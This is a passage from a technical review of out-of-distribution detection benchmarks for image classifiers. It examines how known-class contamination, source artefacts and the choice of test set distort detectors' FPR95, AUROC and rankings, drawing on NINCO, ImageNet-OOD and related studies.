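Yang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that these detectors are extremely sensitive to low-level differences between sources and ignore what the images show. Arithmetic partly supports this view. A detector could separate the two datasets perfectly but be unable to tell a Tiny ImageNet dog from a Tiny ImageNet teapot. The ID group now has 11,207 images, and this detector must accept 10,647 of them to reach 95%. CIFAR-10 supplies 10,000, so the other 647 must come from the 1,207 relabelled images. That is 54% of the relabelled images, and because the detector can't tell these from the rest of Tiny ImageNet, it also accepts about 54% of the OOD images. Relabelling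 therefore raises its FPR95 from 0% to about 54%, close to the results for ODIN and Energy.

The problem may not affect FPR95 at all. If Yang and colleagues had relabelled only 500 images, 95% of the ID group would have been 9,975 images. The imaginary detector could then have rejected every dog from Tiny ImageNet and still had an FPR95 of 0%.

The AUROCs fit less well. CIFAR-10 supplies 89.2% of the new ID group. The imaginary detector correctly orders every pair that includes one of those images and half of the other pairs, which gives it an AUROC of 94.6%. All three real detectors did worse. If the images were unchanged, ODIN's AUROC couldn't have fallen below about 89.0%, even if ODIN had ranked every relabelled image as stranger than every OOD image. The reported figure is 88.8%, which new labels alone can't produce, so something else probably changed between the two tests. The images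 in the new test may have been resized differently and had fewer artefacts. In that case the drop would still count against the old test, but part of it would not come from the relabelled dogs and cats.

Known classes in the outlier data also cause problems during training. When Yang and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet's training images for Outlier Exposure, the classifier learned to be unsure about dogs and cats that it should recognise. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.9% to 91.9%. Their method, UDG, repeatedly sorts the CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet training images into 1,000 groups by their features. If more than 80% of a group belongs to one CIFAR-10 class, UDG gives that class label to the group's unlabelled images. It uses only the images that are still unlabelled as outliers.

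UDG lowered the mean FPR95 over the six relabelled test sets to 36.2%, from 50.5% with Outlier Exposure, and accuracy recovered slightly to 92.9%. Both methods trained on other images from Tiny ImageNet, the source of one test set, so this overlap can't explain the difference between them, and using content evidently helped.

### When a change of source is worth flagging

A detector arguably should flag a new source. Techapanurak and colleagues concede that a black frame "is not invalid by itself", since any image could be an OOD sample. Flagging a new source also has a practical use. Torralba and Efros found that a program that recognises cars well in one dataset may do badly in another, so a change of source can be a sign that the classifier has become less reliable. If a hospital replaces a scanner, an alarm gives the staff a chance to check the classifier before they trust it with the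 new images.

The reply works if the detector is meant to report any change in the data, but not if researchers present the score as evidence that it finds new kinds of object. In the skin-lesion example, a detector that reacts to cameras would refer patients with familiar lesions to a dermatologist because a clinic had bought a new camera. It might also accept an unfamiliar condition photographed with the old one. Ahmed and Courville go further, arguing that a model should cope with changes of camera and compression.

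Failure detection can settle particular cases. Rejecting the Tiny ImageNet dogs is sensible if a CIFAR-10 classifier mistakes them for horses, but not if it labels most of them correctly.

The reply is least convincing for the frame and the resizing artefacts. Both are unintended results of how researchers prepared some files, and a deployed classifier may never receive images with either.

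## Known objects inside the test images

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a photograph from another dataset usually shows none of them. ImageNet-1K has 1,000, including ordinary things such as poles, plates and hay, so photographs without any of them are much harder to find. To check how often the test sets for ImageNet classifiers contain known objects, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected about 400 random images from each set by eye.

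Under their rule, an image is OOD only if it shows no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. An image labelled OOD that does show one is a case of ID contamination. The table gives the share of contaminated images in each set. It leaves out unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

| Test set | Source of the images | Contaminated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes from 50 categories | 59.5 |
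| Species | Wildlife photographs from iNaturalist | 57.0 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6 |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1 |
| 360 open-set classes | An older edition of the ImageNet competition | 26.9 |
| Textures | Describable Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2 |
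| Textures, 43 categories | Describable Textures | 20.0 |
| OpenImage-O | Hand-checked web photographs | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5 |

With samples of this size, the figure for Places could be off by about five percentage points, but the true share is almost certainly above half. The survey doesn't include SUN, the remaining set in Huang and Li's four-set test.

### Categorical and incidental contamination

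In categorical contamination, a whole category of the borrowed dataset falls under a training class. Huang and Li selected the Places categories by name. ImageNet has no class called "hayfield", but it has one called "hay", and a picture from the Places category "hayfield" normally shows hay. Similarly, cornfields overlap with the ImageNet class for corn, and lagoons with those for seashore and lakeshore. Most of the underwater pictures show coral reefs or scuba divers, which are also ImageNet classes.

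Sets drawn from ImageNet-21K are contaminated for a different reason. Their makers excluded the 1,000 ImageNet-1K training classes and treated the rest as new, but some of the rest are broader or narrower versions of the training classes. Both collections take their classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. A bobwhite quail, for example, is a kind of quail, and "quail" is a training class. Other overlaps don't appear in the hierarchy. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in WordNet, yet most of its pictures show German shepherds, another training class.

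Incidental contamination occurs when a picture's category is new but the picture happens to contain a known object. For example, a picture of the sky may include a plane, one of a table knife may include a plate, and one of a desert road may include a pole.

Removing categories by name can't solve this problem. The ViM paper dropped the categories "bubbly", "honeycombed", "cobwebbed" and "spiralled" from Textures because they match ImageNet classes. Known objects still appear in 20.0% of the images in the remaining 43 categories, or roughly 1,000 of 5,160, compared with about 1,400 of 5,640 in the full dataset.

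An automatic filter wouldn't help much. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that a program that could find the contaminated images in a difficult test set would already solve the problem the test poses. They conclude that a person has to look at every image.

### How contamination changes the score

Let p be the share of the supposed OOD set that is really ID. Let a be the share of those images that a detector accepts, and f the share of the true OOD images that it accepts. The measured error rate is:

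pa + (1 − p)f

A perfect detector accepts no true OOD images, so f = 0. If it treats the contaminated images like other ID images, it accepts 95% of them at the usual threshold. Its measured error on Places is then 0.595 × 0.95 = 56.5%, although all of these acceptances are correct.

Contamination also limits the AUROC. When a test pairs a random ID image with a random image from the supposed OOD set, the second image is really ID with probability p. A perfect detector has no reason to rank either image higher in such a pair, so it gets half of these pairs right by chance. It gets all the others right, so its AUROC is:

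p/2 + (1 − p) = 1 − p/2

A perfect detector's AUROC would be about 70% on Places and 87% on Textures. Even if SUN contained no known objects, the detector's average across the four test sets would be only about 89%.

### Scores that are better than perfect

Published scores are often much higher than a perfect detector's. Meza De la Jara and colleagues report an AUROC on Places of 90.0% for Maximum Concept Matching and 92.7% for their own method, which averages several layers. The error rates on Places are 43.7% and 35.7%, well below a perfect detector's 56.5%. Their method's average AUROC over the four sets is 93.5%.

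A real detector can score better than a perfect one only by rejecting many images that contain known objects. If the survey's estimate of p is right, a detector with an error rate of 43.7% accepts at most 73% of those images (a ≤ 73%), even if it makes no mistakes on true OOD images. A detector with an error rate of 35.7% accepts at most 60%.

A low *a* can have several ordinary causes. The known object may be small, partly hidden or near the edge of the picture, whereas the main object in an ImageNet photograph is usually easy to see. A picture may also fit several classes, which then share the probability. For example, a lagoon could reasonably count as a seashore or a lakeshore. If three classes were equally likely, MSP would be about 33%, which is below the 38% threshold for accepting an image with one vision transformer (ViT) that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested.

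More worryingly, the detector may be reacting to the source of the image. An AUROC of 92.7% on Places implies that the detector ranks a contaminated Places image as more anomalous than a random ImageNet photograph at least 88% of the time. This could be because the known objects are small, but it could also be because the two collections differ in framing or photographic style.

It is therefore hard to tell from a Places score how well a detector handles true OOD images. With a measured error of 43.7%, f would be about 1% if a were 73%, but about 20% if a were 60%. Two detectors with the same score could thus miss very different shares of true OOD images, about one in 100 for the first and one in five for the second.

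### Results before and after cleaning

Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated and unclear images from their samples and repeated the tests. The table shows the percentage of images that a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K accepted before and after cleaning, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

| Test set | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 → 39.9 | 58.3 → 32.0 |
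| Species | 66.2 → 40.7 | 49.5 → 16.3 |
| OpenImage-O | 35.2 → 36.1 | 10.2 → 10.1 |
| iNaturalist plants | 15.2 → 14.1 | 2.0 → 0.5 |

Cleaning made a large difference on the two most contaminated sets and little on the other two. It also helped on Textures, where the error rate on a similar ViT with larger input images fell from 54.2% to 43.4% for MSP and from 28.7% to 15.6% for Mahalanobis.

The results for Places can be used to estimate *a*. Excluding the unclear images, the ViT accepted about 73% of the contaminated images with MSP and 76% with Mahalanobis. Both rates are well below 95%, but these images still account for about three quarters of the apparent errors on Places. On Species, images with known objects made up more than 85% of a strong detector's apparent errors.

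Contamination with known objects makes borrowed datasets look harder than they are, although the usual complaint is that they are too easy. Mahalanobis has a 58.3% error rate on Places, but nearly half of that error disappears when the known objects are removed. Some of the difficulty is real, because cleaned Places is still much harder for this model than OpenImage-O or the plant images.

Contamination raises the measured error above f only if the detector accepts known objects more often than unknown ones (a > f). If it accepts them less often, contamination lowers the measured error and makes the set look slightly easier. This may be why MSP's error on OpenImage-O rose after cleaning, though a change of 0.9 points in such a small sample amounts to only a few images.

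### Why better detectors lose more

MSP and Mahalanobis were 1.2 percentage points apart on Places before cleaning and 7.9 points apart afterwards. If a fraction p of the test images is contaminated and two detectors accept the same share of those images, the measured gap between the detectors is (1 − p) times the real one, because they can differ only on the true OOD images. On Places, this shrinks the gap from 7.9 points to 3.2. Mahalanobis also accepted slightly more of the contaminated images, which narrowed the gap by another 2 points, to 1.2.

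This second effect penalises a detector for recognising known objects. At Places' level of contamination, accepting one percentage point more of the known objects lowers a detector's score as much as accepting 1.5 points more of the unknown ones, so a better detector could rank below a worse one.

Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing a ViT with a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. The ViT recognised the pole beside the desert road and was confident enough to accept the picture, which counted as an error. The ResNet didn't recognise any object with confidence, so it rejected the picture, which counted as a success. Another picture shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. The ViT correctly identified the oranges, and this again counted as an error. The ResNet wrongly predicted a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was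 low enough that it rejected the picture, which counted as a success.

These pictures can put a stronger classifier at a disadvantage, but higher accuracy doesn't always mean a larger penalty. The most accurate model in the comparison classifies 87.2% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.5% for the ViT in the table. Its MSP error on Places fell from 55.8% to 38.6% after cleaning, which implies that it accepted about 68% of the contaminated images, compared with 73% for the less accurate ViT. The penalty probably also depends on how confident a model is about small or partly hidden objects.

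### Who decides what counts as a known object?

The survey's percentages depend on what people count as belonging to an ImageNet class. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked the images themselves, using WordNet's definitions, dictionaries and, for difficult cases, sources such as Wikipedia. An ImageNet class can have several names, and they ruled out any image that fits any of them. The orangutan class includes both the scientific name of the Bornean species and the general name "orangutan", so a Sumatran orangutan can't count as OOD. A northern elephant seal can count as OOD because it isn't a sea lion, and one way to tell them apart is that sea lions have visible ears.

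Such distinctions are reasonable, but the rule about backgrounds is more debatable. Most people would say the desert photograph shows a road, not a pole. If only the main subject counted, p would be lower and a high score on Places would be easier to defend. But a perfect detector could reach an AUROC of 92.7% only if p were no higher than about 15%. Hayfields, cornfields, lagoons, oceans and underwater scenes alone make up a tenth of the 50 Places categories, so the rule would have to be very lenient.

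As with the parked car in a street scene, the right rule depends on the application. Removing pictures that contain known objects avoids having to label them ID or OOD, whereas Yang and colleagues moved them to the ID group in their relabelled CIFAR tests. But after removal, the test no longer covers unfamiliar things next to familiar ones, which a deployed classifier will encounter.

### Use of the cleaned sets

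Bitterwolf and colleagues published the 2,715 images left after they cleaned samples from eleven test sets. They recommend that anyone who tests on the original sets also report results on the cleaned ones.

At least some later researchers have kept using the original collections. In 2025, Meza De la Jara and colleagues used the four-set test and cited the originals. Their Places error rates of 43.67% and 35.71% also can't come from the cleaned sample. All the rates that Bitterwolf and colleagues published for that sample correspond to whole numbers of images out of 153, and these two don't. One paper isn't enough to tell how common this is, but uncleaned Places scores were still appearing in new work two years after the survey.

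Researchers have practical reasons to keep using the original sets. They want to compare their detectors with older ones, whose published scores come from the uncleaned images, and the cleaned samples are small. With 153 images, an error rate of 32% is uncertain by about seven percentage points in either direction, so a new detector would need a fairly large advantage for the difference to be clear. Reporting results on both the original and cleaned sets, as Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest, would allow comparison with older work and show how much of the error comes from known objects.

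## Tests made of unseen classes

Removing the known objects from Places leaves a cleaner set of scenes, but a score on it still only measures how well a detector rejects scenes. Researchers can test whether a detector detects new kinds of object by showing it photographs that contain them but otherwise resemble the training data. Places69 is the equivalent test for scene classifiers, and Outlier Exposure barely helped on it. Ahmed and Courville argued in 2019 that tests of this sort should be the standard ones.

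### Which changes should raise an alarm

Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A classifier in real use will receive pictures from other cameras and with other compression. These are covariate shifts, and a useful system should cope with them.
2. It will also receive pictures of things outside its classes. No available answer is right for these semantic shifts, so the system should flag them.
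3. The task determines which changes are semantic.
4. A test should therefore fix the task first, then change what matters to that task and as little else as possible.

A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a program that classifies scenes, but not for one that recognises objects, because the bed is still a bed. Ahmed and Courville say that wanting the object recogniser to be less certain about the bed because of the kitchen means asking for a biased model. That seems a little hasty, because lower confidence is appropriate if the program makes more mistakes in odd surroundings, although it would be better still if it didn't make them.

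Their examples of real uses include camera traps that should report an invasive species and diagnostic tools that should notice an unfamiliar disease. The new species or disease may look a lot like the known ones, whereas house numbers rarely look like trucks. They accept that the older tests may have some value as a very preliminary check.

### Leaving one class out

They recommend the test their pixel rule failed, in which they leave out each CIFAR-10 class in turn and try to detect it. This test needs no second dataset. The left-out class comes from the same collection as the other classes, so they share most traces of their source.

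They did the same with STL-10, a similar dataset with larger pictures, and with five groups of closely related ImageNet classes. The table gives the average precision in percent.

| Training data | Classes | Chance | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 36.6 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 22.3 |
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| Snakes | 9 | 11.1 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
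| Spiders | 6 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 24.2 |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7 | 42.6 | 44.6 |

The CIFAR-10 average combines very different results for different missing classes. MSP scored 49.1% when deer were missing but only 14.1% when automobiles were, probably because the classifier confidently mistook many automobiles for trucks. Missing trucks were easier to detect, at 27.2%. The classifiers themselves were good, with about 96% accuracy on the classes they were trained on.

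Ahmed and Courville also tried to improve the features. They trained the network on a second task, predicting how each picture had been rotated, in the hope that it would rely more on whole shapes. MSP's average precision on CIFAR-10 rose from 34.9% to 40.2%, and accuracy rose by 0.8 points. On the hounds the gain was less than a point. Another change, hiding a random square near the middle of each training image, improved accuracy slightly, but average precision fell to 34.4%. They took this as a sign that a more accurate classifier can be worse at detecting new classes. The drop is within the variation between runs, so it's safer to say that the extra accuracy didn't help.

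### Why these figures can't be set beside an AUROC

An average precision of 34.9% can't be compared directly with the AUROCs of 80% or 90% common elsewhere, because the two metrics have different scales. Suppose a detector ranks ten images from most to least anomalous, nine from known classes and one from the missing class, and the new image comes third. Seven of the nine known images rank below it, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 78%. To catch the new image, the detector must also reject the two known images above it, so its precision at that point and its average precision are both 1/3, or 33%.

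Now suppose the detector is the same but the test has nine new images, all with that same score. The AUROC is still 78%, but the detector rejects all nine along with the two known images, so the average precision is 9/11, or 82%.

The chance level changes too. It is 8.3% for the hounds, because one test image in twelve is new, whereas for an AUROC it is always 50%. The rows of the table aren't directly comparable with each other either. Cars and spiders have almost the same score, but that score is twice the chance level for cars and barely above it for spiders.

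Ahmed and Courville deliberately left out the AUROC because they regard it as too optimistic when anomalies are rare. In the first example, the detector has a decent-sounding AUROC of 78% but gives two false alarms for every correct one.

### Fixed collections for ImageNet classifiers

Repeating this test for every class of ImageNet-1K would mean training 1,000 classifiers. Most later researchers instead kept one classifier and collected photographs of other classes. Each collection below provides a single split into known and unknown classes. Ahmed and Courville had advised against relying on a single split because it might favour some detectors by accident.

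*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced **ImageNet-O**, a set of ImageNet-22K images chosen to fool a classifier. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, the classifier was a ResNet-50 for 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes. Choosing images this way can distort comparisons between detectors. Suppose two equally good detectors each wrongly accept 200 of 1,000 images of unseen classes, with 100 images in common. A test made of the 200 images that fooled the first detector gives it an error rate of 100% and the second one 50%. Detectors that use a ResNet-50 could be at a similar disadvantage on ImageNet-O. Such a set is still a good source of examples to study, but a poor basis for comparing detectors built on different networks.

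**Species** contains 700,000 photographs of 1,316 species that its makers selected for being absent from ImageNet-21K, although the largest group, fungi, largely overlaps with the ImageNet class "mushroom". The dataset comes from *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), which criticises earlier research for using small images and few classes, and moves to high-resolution images and hundreds of classes. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) adds that earlier tests treat a whole image as the anomaly, whereas a strange object on a road appears among familiar ones. Both works therefore also include driving scenes in which the detector has to mark the anomalous region. In these larger settings, the Max-Logit detector, which uses the highest logit without the softmax, did better than earlier methods.

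**Semantic Shift Benchmark.** *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) introduced this benchmark to separate new content from low-level differences. The ImageNet version has an easy and a hard half, each with 1,000 classes from ImageNet-21K, assigned by the distance between classes in the WordNet hierarchy. The main finding was that classifiers that are more accurate on known classes also tend to be better at detecting new ones. Salehi and colleagues call this surprising because a stronger classifier might be expected to overfit its training classes.

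That correlation doesn't hold for every detector. When Bitterwolf and colleagues compared models on their own test set, MSP's mean error generally fell as accuracy rose. The pattern disappeared when they used the best detector for each model, and some of the most accurate models did surprisingly badly.

Scores on the hard half are low. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* reports that a standard ResNet-50 has an AUROC of 72.1% with MSP and 77.2% with SCALE, a more recent detector. The scores may be low partly because many of the images contain known objects, which Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 41.6% of them. At that rate, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 79%, so SCALE may be much closer to the practical limit than it appears.

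### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) after finding many objects from ImageNet classes in the existing test sets. It has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. More than half of the classes come from the Species dataset. The others come from collections of food, scenes, nursing-home equipment and everyday objects, or from websites such as Flickr.

They looked at every photograph, using the same strict definition of a known object as in their survey. Beside each one they displayed a vision transformer's five most likely ImageNet classes, as a reminder of what might be in the picture. They removed a photograph if a known object was even partly visible, if they weren't sure, or if the new object was missing, as in pictures of animal tracks. They did this themselves instead of paying online workers, so that they could research difficult cases and decide them consistently.

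The Mahalanobis detector on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K had the lowest mean error. These are some of its worst classes, with the share of each class's images it accepted at the threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution (ID) images.

| New class | Accepted (%) | Similar ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98 | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91 | Barn spider |
| Donut | 84 | Bagel |
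| Chicken quesadilla | 73 | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69 | Carbonara |

Many people would also mistake a fur seal for a sea lion, though few would mistake a donut for a bagel. But a ViT classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, recognised 92% of the fur seals and labelled only 6% as sea lions. The model behind the best detector was also trained on ImageNet-21K before its final training on the 1,000 classes, so its training data presumably included labelled fur seals. The detector still accepted nearly all of them.

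That overlap could also help a detector, since pretraining might be most useful for new classes that belong to ImageNet-21K. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked for this and found no substantial difference between those classes and the rest.

They chose varied and difficult classes rather than a random sample of unknown things, which they say is impossible to draw. The mean error therefore doesn't predict the error in any particular application. The results for individual classes are more useful, because someone building an app to identify food can check the result for donuts and ignore the one for seals.

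### ImageNet-OOD and the advantage of newer detectors

NINCO's photographs come from many sources, and *ImageNet-OOD* argues that a small set collected differently from ImageNet may contain hidden covariate shifts that a detector can exploit. The paper's test set, also called ImageNet-OOD, uses only ImageNet-21K pictures, which come from the same collection process as the training data.

Its makers removed the 1,000 training classes and every class above or below them in WordNet. Then they removed all living things, because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones. "Herbivore", for example, has pictures of cattle but isn't listed above the cattle class. They also removed classes that fall under the broadest plausible reading of a training class. A classifier that separates dogs from vehicles could equally be separating animals from vehicles, in which case a cat arguably belongs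 to a known class.

Some classes are far apart in WordNet but look the same in photographs. Nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is a training class. The researchers therefore spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and another six checking the images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table compares the detectors' average AUROCs, in percent, on OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD. The photographs in OpenImage-O come from outside ImageNet.

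| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 |

ASH-B, which removes or evens out many of the network's feature values before computing a score, beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but loses to it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD. No detector beats MSP by even one point on ImageNet-OOD. Max-Logit makes a small gain there, although it ranks the new classes almost exactly as MSP does, because it gives higher scores to ImageNet pictures that the classifier gets wrong. These pictures count as ID, so scoring them higher raises the AUROC, but a user is unlikely to want more confidence in misclassified pictures.

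Another experiment changed only the appearance of a picture. The classifier recognised an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and with 98% after the researchers zoomed in. MSP scored the zoomed picture as less anomalous than 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but for ViM the figure fell from above 99% to 61.6%. One picture is weak evidence, but a broader comparison is more convincing. When known classes appeared as sketches and new classes as photographs, every detector scored the sketches as more anomalous more often than not. MSP's AUROC was 46.4% and ViM's was 31.8%.

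This is good evidence that part of the apparent progress since MSP came from covariate shift, but it doesn't prove that all of it did. The two test sets also differ in content, and ImageNet-OOD has no animals or plants, although animals make up a large part of ImageNet-1K. All the networks were convolutional and trained only on ImageNet-1K, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that Mahalanobis and ViM clearly beat MSP on NINCO with a pretrained ViT.

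### Results from 2026

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) tested a new detector, SAID, on a mixture of old and new datasets. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's features as a long list of numbers, only a few of which are active for any one image. SAID does this at several layers. It compares the active features with the average for the classifier's predicted class and rejects the image if they differ too much.

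The table gives AUROCs in percent for a ViT. RMDS is relative Mahalanobis.

| Test set | RMDS | SAID |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| NINCO | 87.2 | 87.3 |
| iNaturalist | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| OpenImage-O | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| Textures | 89.3 | 95.3 |
| MNIST digits | 91.4 | 98.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 91.9 | 98.2 |
| COVID medical images | 91.6 | 98.1 |
| **Mean** | 89.0 | 92.4 |

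SAID's mean is 3.4 points higher, but almost all of the difference comes from the last four sets. The detectors are practically tied on the two sets of difficult new classes. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, SAID accepts 47.8% of NINCO and 83.8% of the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. A random detector would accept 95% of each.

Textures were easiest to separate at earlier layers, whereas NINCO was easiest at the last one. Adding earlier layers improved SAID's AUROC on every set, so they also help with new objects, but they help most with images that look different at a glance.

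### When the training labels give no reason to notice

A more basic objection to these tests is that a classifier trained only on the known classes may be unable to detect some new ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier trained only to separate cars from trucks. Its training doesn't reward it for learning what makes a dog different from both. If a dog happens to have the features that the classifier uses to tell trucks from cars, the classifier may confidently call it a truck.

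In a similar test with real images, they trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* turns this idea into mathematics. Let μ_i be the centre of class i, the average of its inputs. The semantic difference space S contains every direction that can be built from differences between class centres:

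S = span{μ_1 − μ_2, …, μ_(k−1) − μ_k}

The paper proves, under some assumptions, that training a simple linear classifier shrinks its weights to zero in all directions outside S. Changes in those directions, however large, then have no effect on the classifier's output.

One of the paper's experiments has four classes centred at (2, 2, 2, 2), (2, −2, 2, 2), (−2, 2, 2, 2) and (−2, −2, 2, 2). Only the first two numbers distinguish the classes, so S consists of those two directions. A new class at (2, 2, −2, −2) is 5.7 units from the first class but has the same first two numbers, and MSP's AUROC was 50.5%. A new class at (0, 2, 2, 2) is only 2 units from the first class, but it lies halfway between two classes along a direction in S and was much easier to detect, with an AUROC of 78.4%.

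The same researchers then trained two ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet pictures that included 100 dog breeds. One had a single class for all the dogs and 99 classes of other things. The other had only dog classes, one for each breed. In tests with 26 unseen breeds, MSP had an AUROC of 51.4% with the first classifier and 74.0% with the second. Fourteen other detectors also stayed close to 50% with the first.

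Calling that result a failure would be unfair, though, because an unseen breed is still a dog, and a classifier with one dog class labels it correctly. The dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment are almost undetectable too, but no known class fits them, so the classifier's answer is wrong.

Whether an undetectable class belongs in a test depends on what the test is for. Such a class can't help to choose between two detectors if neither has the information needed to detect it. But an unavoidable error is just as bad for a person who relies on the system, so a safety test should keep such classes and treat the result as a limit of the whole system.

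For the larger ImageNet tests, the evidence suggests that a trained classifier's features contain much of the information needed to separate unseen classes from known ones. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* trains a linear probe on these features, using labelled examples of both ID and OOD images. The probe's AUROC was 93.6% on NINCO, where the best ordinary detector reached 85.2%, and 96.8% on the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, where the best reached 77.2%. But the hard half contains so many known objects that a perfect detector should get only 79%, so the probe must also be using something else. For example, it may have learned to label all lorikeets as OOD, because the test set has many rainbow lorikeets and ImageNet-1K has only one lorikeet class.

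Li and colleagues ran similar probes and were more pessimistic, because even with labelled examples their probe couldn't cleanly separate ImageNet-OOD from the training classes. They call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, which goes too far, since a linear probe's error sets no limit for detectors that draw curved boundaries. Their more important result seems to be that keeping only the feature directions that best separate ImageNet-OOD improved the Mahalanobis detector on that set but made it worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The useful directions depend on what the unknown objects are, which can't be known in advance.

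Extra information may help. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to list the visible parts of each known class, such as the body and handle of a basket. Their detector finds these parts in a picture, then checks whether each looks right and whether they fit together. A bucket should fail the first check because its body has the wrong texture, and a cup should fail the second because its handle is in the wrong place. The researchers report that the method cuts the false positive rate on CUB, a collection of bird species, by about 55%. The list of parts contains knowledge that the class labels don't provide, so the result is compatible with the objection.

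### Disputed boundaries

People also disagree about where a class ends. *Natural Adversarial Examples* counts pastry dough as a new class, although ImageNet-1K already has a class for dough. Ahmed and Courville decided against using a group of beetles because leaf beetles and ladybugs seemed to overlap. Violins and violas are different instruments, but most people can't tell them apart unless they see both together.

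Careful selection reduces such cases but has drawbacks. ImageNet-OOD leaves out biological classes to avoid disputes over them, which also removes the close relatives that a camera trap would need to detect. NINCO keeps these relatives and relies on its makers' research. One questionable decision has a limited effect in NINCO because each of the 64 classes contributes at most 1.6 percentage points to the mean error. Readers who think a fur seal is too similar to a sea lion can also leave that class out.

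*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) grades ImageNet-21K images by the size of their semantic and covariate shifts and tests detectors on each combination. This avoids a yes-or-no decision about whether each class is out-of-distribution, but researchers still have to choose how to measure the shift. Detectors did best when the semantic shift was large and the covariate shift was small, so a change in appearance doesn't always make new classes easier to detect. GradNorm, a detector based on the network's gradients, scored about the same at every level of semantic shift, which suggests that it responds mainly to something else.

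### Users who want to know about both

An alarm for covariate shift is useful when the classifier can't cope with the change, as can happen when a hospital gets a new scanner. Yang and colleagues proposed full-spectrum detection, which counts covariate-shifted pictures of known classes as in-distribution (ID), and they report that existing detectors perform significantly worse in this setting. Some of the "false alarms" in such a test may be pictures that the classifier misclassifies.

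With the sketches in *ImageNet-OOD*, MSP's AUROC was 46.4% when every sketch of a known class counted as ID, and 76.8% when only the correctly classified ones did. Much of the apparent weakness came from MSP giving low scores to sketches that the network had misclassified.

*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* supports this with an experiment on DomainNet, which has pictures of the same objects in six styles. It trained classifiers to recognise objects in five of the styles and tested them on the sixth. The table gives, in percent, the classifiers' accuracy on the new style and two detectors' AUROC for separating it from the familiar styles.

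| New style | Accuracy | MSP | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick drawings | 14.5 | 80.4 | 88.0 |
| Infographics | 21.9 | 76.2 | 82.7 |
| Clip art | 61.7 | 53.0 | 73.7 |

Accuracy on the familiar styles was between 69% and 74%. MSP often flagged the two styles that the classifier couldn't handle but rarely flagged clip art, which the classifier still handled fairly well. KNN, which measures the distance to the most similar training images, flagged clip art much more often. MSP is probably the better choice here for deciding whether to trust an answer, and KNN for detecting that the pictures have changed.

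## How the choice of test set changes which detector looks best

A single faulty dataset can decide which detector has the best average if its fault favours one kind of detector. Other faults lower every detector's score by roughly the same amount, which makes the scores wrong but leaves the ranking useful for choosing a detector.

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis under identical conditions. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and took OOD images from seven datasets. After excluding pairs that shared too many classes, they had 16 pairs of training and OOD data. They fixed all settings in advance, without using OOD images. For ODIN, they used T = 1000 and no input perturbation.

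No detector had the highest AUROC on every pair of training and out-of-distribution test sets. Mahalanobis beat MSP on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12, and ODIN beat MSP on 14. Mahalanobis lost to MSP only when the training data was CIFAR-100 and the test images came from CIFAR-10 or STL-10, both of which contain ordinary photographs of objects.

The table gives the AUROCs in percent for CIFAR-100. In the last two columns, Tajwar and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on each test set.

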